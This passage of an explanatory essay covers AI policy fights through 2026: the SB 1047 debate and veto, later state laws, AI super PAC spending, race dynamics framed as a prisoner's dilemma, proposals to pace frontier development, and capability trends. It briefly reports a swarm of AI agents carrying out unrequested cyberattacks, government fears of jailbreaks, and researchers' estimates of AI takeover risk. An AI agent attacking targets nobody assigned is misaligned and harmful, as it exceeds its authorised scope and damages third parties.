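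It also claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way. This is false of the final bill, because in August Wiener added a $10 million spending floor for fine-tuning that no agency could lower. The floor would have exempted nearly everyone who adapts an open model.

The bill still posed a real difficulty for developers of the largest open models, who would also have had to take reasonable care that modified copies didn't cause a critical harm, and to consider what users might do after removing the safeguards. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for such users and cut them off, but Meta can't do that with Llama. The bill excluded harms to which the model didn't materially contribute, but it would still have made publishing a frontier model riskier, and start-ups that build on such models would have suffered if Meta had stopped publishing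 them. This is the firm's best objection, but its weight depends on whether a published model could really help someone kill thousands of people. If it could, that would support the rule, because nobody can recall a model once it is published.

### Would companies leave?

Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047 would drive developers out of California. Wiener replied that moving wouldn't help, because the bill applied to anyone who did business in the state. The firm answered that the bill contained no such provision and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders, so a developer could escape the bill by leaving. The final text doesn't contain the provision either. But a developer who trained a model in Texas and sold it in California would still be releasing it in California, and a court might well have applied the bill's rules on release.

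As evidence, the firm mentioned that Apple and Meta had recently held back AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. This is a fair example of rules slowing the spread of AI, but neither company had moved its researchers. The firm also cited Tesla's move to Texas and a new Apple campus in North Carolina, but these had nothing to do with AI law.

SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can observe whether it would have driven companies out of California. The state did pass a lighter AI safety law in 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have their headquarters there. This is weak evidence against the warning, since a lighter law gives companies less reason to move.

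### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

The state Senate passed the final version 29 to 9, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of their actual risks. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether people used a system for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

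Like the firm, Newsom thought the threshold was a poor measure of danger and wanted rules about uses of AI. Earlier that month he had told a conference that the bill would have a "chilling effect on the industry" (TheWrap, *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence 'Safety' Bill*), a phrase the firm had used in its letter. He then asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li to lead a group that would propose new guardrails. Fortune (2024) noted that Li had been a vocal opponent of the bill and that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Andreessen Horowitz was one of its investors.

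But the firm feared that the bill would cover too many models, whereas Newsom thought it might miss dangerous ones, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that he had the better argument. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer", while Newsom wrote that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting and might have to act without Congress. Senator Scott Wiener complained in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the governor was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

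It's hard to know how much the firm's campaign contributed to the veto. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, and any of them could probably have reached the governor without the firm's help.

### The fight over later laws

The veto didn't stop state regulation for long. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but reserves most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the main duties of these companies are to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks (those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage) and a transparency report for each model they release. The state doesn't tell them what the plan must contain. Smaller developers above the compute threshold have to publish only a brief report.

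In December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. Its authors included Alex Bores, a member of the State Assembly.

Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged that SB 53 made some allowance for start-ups, but still objected that it regulated how companies develop AI. By then the firm had turned to seeking federal preemption of state AI laws. Its best argument is that fifty states could pass fifty different laws, which a start-up with one lawyer would find much harder to follow than Google would. So far the two most prominent safety laws don't support this argument, since both largely exempt small companies and New York copied much of California's law. The argument is stronger for the many state bills on hiring, chatbots or medical uses of AI, which can apply to companies of any size.

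Congress has been reluctant to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of them for ten years, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Republican leaders failed to add preemption to the annual defense bill that December, and President Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatens states with the loss of some federal money, but a president can't repeal a state law on his own. The firm's founders were still paying for a campaign for a national standard when Americans voted in November 2026.

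### Leading the Future

Most of that money goes through Leading the Future, a super PAC that launched in August 2025. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. A rival network, Public First, has received money from Anthropic and its executives and supports stronger safeguards.

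Spending totals vary by source. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by Molly White, counts $79 million in spending by all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal records to count $50.7 million from the two main networks in the primaries alone.

The largest share of the money went to Bores's congressional primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, by Sataua's figures. Sledge gives a somewhat lower total of $21.3 million for both sides. Bores lost in June 2026. His defeat may frighten other legislators who are considering AI laws, which was presumably the purpose. But his opponents spent only about half as much as his supporters, so money can't fully explain the result. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan,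 *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

After that, the network grew cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and campaign finance experts told him the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats.

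The network did badly in close races. In South Carolina, two super PACs that Stan links to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. In Montana, the network spent about $590,000 on another Republican, Aaron Flint, who also lost.

Party probably mattered more than AI money in all of these defeats. Democrats did very well across the country, winning the governorships of Texas and Ohio, and most Republicans in the closest races lost, whichever AI network had backed them. In Florida, Leading the Future spent about $260,000 on the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who beat a Republican who had received more than three times as much from Public First. Nobody can tell from the results alone whether the money helped a little or hurt a little. Sam Altman, whose company's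 president is one of the largest donors, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the elections.

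## Why do many safety researchers expect the race to continue, and what has slowed AI so far?

Many AI safety researchers have the opposite worry to the accelerationists. They expect companies and countries to keep building more powerful AI, even if the builders themselves think it's dangerous, because each fears that a rival will get there first. Most of these researchers would like to prevent this race, and many campaign for the laws that accelerationists oppose.

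By December 2026 the best models were improving faster than before, but the federal government, local voters and one of the leading companies had each slowed some part of AI development.

### Two developers

Suppose that only two companies, A and B, can build the next generation of AI, and that each must either slow down for a year or race. Score each outcome from 0 (terrible for that company) to 4 (excellent):

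| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

Both companies would rather slow down together than race together. But if B slows, A does better by racing (4 instead of 3), and if B races, A still does better by racing (1 instead of 0). B reasons the same way, so they both race and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each company gains by breaking its promise. Someone with power over both, usually a government, has to enforce a deal to slow down.

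The payoff of 4 is debatable, because a company that races alone may not win anything worth having. If racing could easily produce an AI that nobody can control, winning alone might be worse than slowing down together. If each 4 is changed to a 2, and p is the probability that B slows, then A gets 3p on average by slowing and 2p + (1 − p) by racing, so it should slow if p is more than 1/2. In this version, the companies need good reason to trust each other, but they don't need anyone to punish cheats.

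Trusting rivals to slow down gets harder as the number of developers grows. If a developer has five rivals and thinks each has an independent 80% chance of slowing, the chance that all five do is about 33%.

Andreessen similarly argues that China would carry on if America slowed down. He concludes that America should go faster, whereas safety researchers tend to look for ways to make a deal possible.

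### What researchers expect

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, expects that developers will probably not slow down significantly (*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic makes this worse, because a company that races to set a good example also gives its rivals a reason to race. But he thinks America is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

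David Dalrymple, who used to work on a British government program called Safeguarded AI, argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026) that global coordination on the safe use of AI is no longer plausible. Yet he puts the chance of catastrophe at about 5%, partly because he hopes that well-behaved AI systems will work together against dangerous ones.

Paul Christiano, who heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, was speaking as a private citizen when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was perhaps a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of AI taking over in the next year at closer to 10% than 1%, and said it would be significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead. The gap between the two risk estimates makes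 sense only if he thinks there is a fair chance that they won't.

Christiano expects slowing down to be "very costly and painful". If a company built a very powerful system and then held it back for safety reasons, spies might steal it or the methods behind it, and the company would have lost its lead for nothing. So he wants laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets. On this argument, the threat of Chinese theft is a reason to pause early, although accelerationists usually cite China as a reason not to pause.

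Other researchers think a coordinated slowdown is achievable, or at least worth preparing for. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AI will surpass all human experts before 2029, while Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20%. But Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that both think America should stop antagonizing China if it is going to need a global treaty.

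A deal also requires a way to detect cheating. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing, noting which chips ran each job and what the job was for, and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20% under a slowdown, while serving customers takes up 51%. The company can therefore keep earning money, which makes slowing down less painful than the 0 in the table suggests. They admit the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

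Their plan covers companies that agree to take part, but backslashN sees a problem with everyone else. Some proposed agreements would let researchers publish better algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster of computers large enough to make dangerous use of them. If Anthropic can train a leading model with fewer than 10^26 operations, smaller clusters that nobody watches may soon be large enough. A slowdown among a few leading companies would therefore be much easier to check than a worldwide one, but it might not last long.

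### Anthropic changes its mind

Anthropic's founders set up the company largely because they were worried about AI safety. Its policy was to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors continued. Company A in the first table reasons the same way.

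That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. The attacks did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

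Amodei's plan had three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
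- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

This is an attempt to move from the first table to the second, since the evaluators would give each company a reason to believe the others. Amodei also conceded to those who had opposed a pause in 2023 that slowing down "made little sense back then", because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

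According to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably. Karpf was less impressed because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doesn't think an industry should police itself, however sincere Amodei may be.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has been much more hostile to Amodei's warnings. In June 2025, he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He argued that developers make AI safe by working in the open, not by building it in secret and then assuring everyone that it's safe. Openness lets more people find flaws, but it also lets more developers join the race, and they are potential customers for Nvidia's chips.

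By November, the coordination Amodei wanted had made a little progress. Amodei (2026) noted in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a White House accord had recommended steps like embedded evaluators across the industry, and that the United States had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

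OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies stop at agreed limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One of his measures was pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before its later training. It is an imperfect measure because it leaves out the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's, though rivals don't usually share such numbers.

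### The government takes two models offline

The most dramatic interruption to AI progress in 2026 came from the Trump administration, which Andreessen and Horowitz had backed. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company couldn't tell which of its customers were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

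The administration's stated reason was national security. Officials feared that hostile users would "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. According to Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (2026), Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government to such a trick.

The government later let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos, and on June 30 it lifted the remaining restrictions. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic also agreed to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. OpenAI, too, limited a release at the government's request.

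The order kept two of the world's best models from customers for 18 days but set no limit on training. Its longer-term effect may be larger, because a company that has watched the government switch off a rival's product will probably ask for permission before releasing its own, even if no law requires it. Andreessen had warned of this sort of control under Biden.

Most investors who had attacked Biden's policy didn't attack this one. Techdirt, a hostile critic, found some of them loudly defending Trump and others "conspicuously quiet". The defenders can consistently want America to beat China and want to keep a powerful hacking tool away from Chinese spies. But this order also took the models away from every American start-up that used them, and accelerationists had said for years that officials couldn't be trusted with such power. They probably wouldn't have been as patient with a Democratic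 president.

Safety activists seem to have had little to do with it. The government was worried about misuse, as safety researchers are, but it acted on a tip from a large company.

### Votes against data centers

Local opposition to data centers is the closest thing to the popular backlash that accelerationists fear. In November 2026, voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local measures. People who live near these projects mostly complain about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland. Some also dislike AI, but few of them are trying to prevent a catastrophe.

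Heatmap Pro, a research service that follows fights over energy projects, counted at least 25 American data centers that developers canceled in 2025 after local opposition. Together they would have used 4.7 gigawatts, about as much as four or five large nuclear reactors produce. Heatmap Pro also found that 99 of roughly 770 planned projects, about one in eight, were in dispute. Those figures predate the latest votes, so the disputed share is probably higher now. After canceling a project, a developer can often build in a county with less opposition.

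Total AI computing capacity is still growing quickly. *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the amount added each quarter is doubling every nine months (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). America has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, against about 10% for China, so American zoning disputes matter far more than most.

But this measure lags behind politics. A large data center takes years to plan and build, so the chips that companies installed in 2026 went mostly into buildings that won approval before the opposition grew. If voters have begun to restrict construction, the effect might not show up in the figures until 2028.

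### A delay that Anthropic chose

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei wanted time to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". Some news reports made this sound as though the company was holding back a finished product. Nolan (2026), for example, reports the delay in training under the headline *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

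The delay is at least six weeks, and he promised to extend it if he isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects are continuing, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Anthropic has taken other steps that may slow it down as much:

- It is moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security. It had already moved dozens.
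- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.
- After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on future models. Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days.

In the two-developer example nobody slows down alone, but Anthropic did so for six weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Still, Anthropic can probably catch up after such a short delay. Caution also has rewards, since Amodei says that recruits often choose Anthropic for its safety practices, and the company's shares rose by about 7% on the news. Slowing down alone for six weeks apparently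 doesn't score a 0, though doing so for two years might.

This was the company's own choice. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted it. Activists may have influenced him, since more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on November 19, the day its shares began trading. But he had been calling for a slower pace since September, so the protest can't fully explain the decision.

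### Has progress slowed?

None of this has yet had a visible effect on what the best models can do. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the top score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that, with the faster growth starting around April 2024. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which Bogaart and colleagues say is above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

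The evaluation group METR looks at the skills most useful for AI research itself. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR found that these skills are also improving fast and getting harder to measure.

Whether politics could slow AI progress depends partly on what drives it, because opponents can easily see and block data centers but not better algorithms. Kaplan wrote in December that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent gains in capability. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that improved training methods let models reach a higher level with the same computing power or less, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). He expects progress to speed up further as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs don't get much bigger, IT之家 reports.

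Yet Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Customers use much of that computing power, but researchers also need a lot of it to find better algorithms, because many of the ideas they test fail.

In one simple model, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is the amount of research labor, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. If AI quadruples the labor but computing power stays the same, progress becomes only about 2.1 times as fast. To make it four times as fast, a company must quadruple the computing power too.

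Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this model to challenge METR's estimate that AI itself caused 80% of the recent speedup in Anthropic's research. He argues that the company would have bought more computing power to keep its faster researchers busy, and that AI's own share falls below half after accounting for this. The true figure is uncertain. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

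If Tadepalli is right, a shortage of data centers would slow progress at the frontier even though algorithms drive most of the gains. A company could protect its research for a while by using fewer chips to serve customers, so the shortage would probably slow the spread of AI first.
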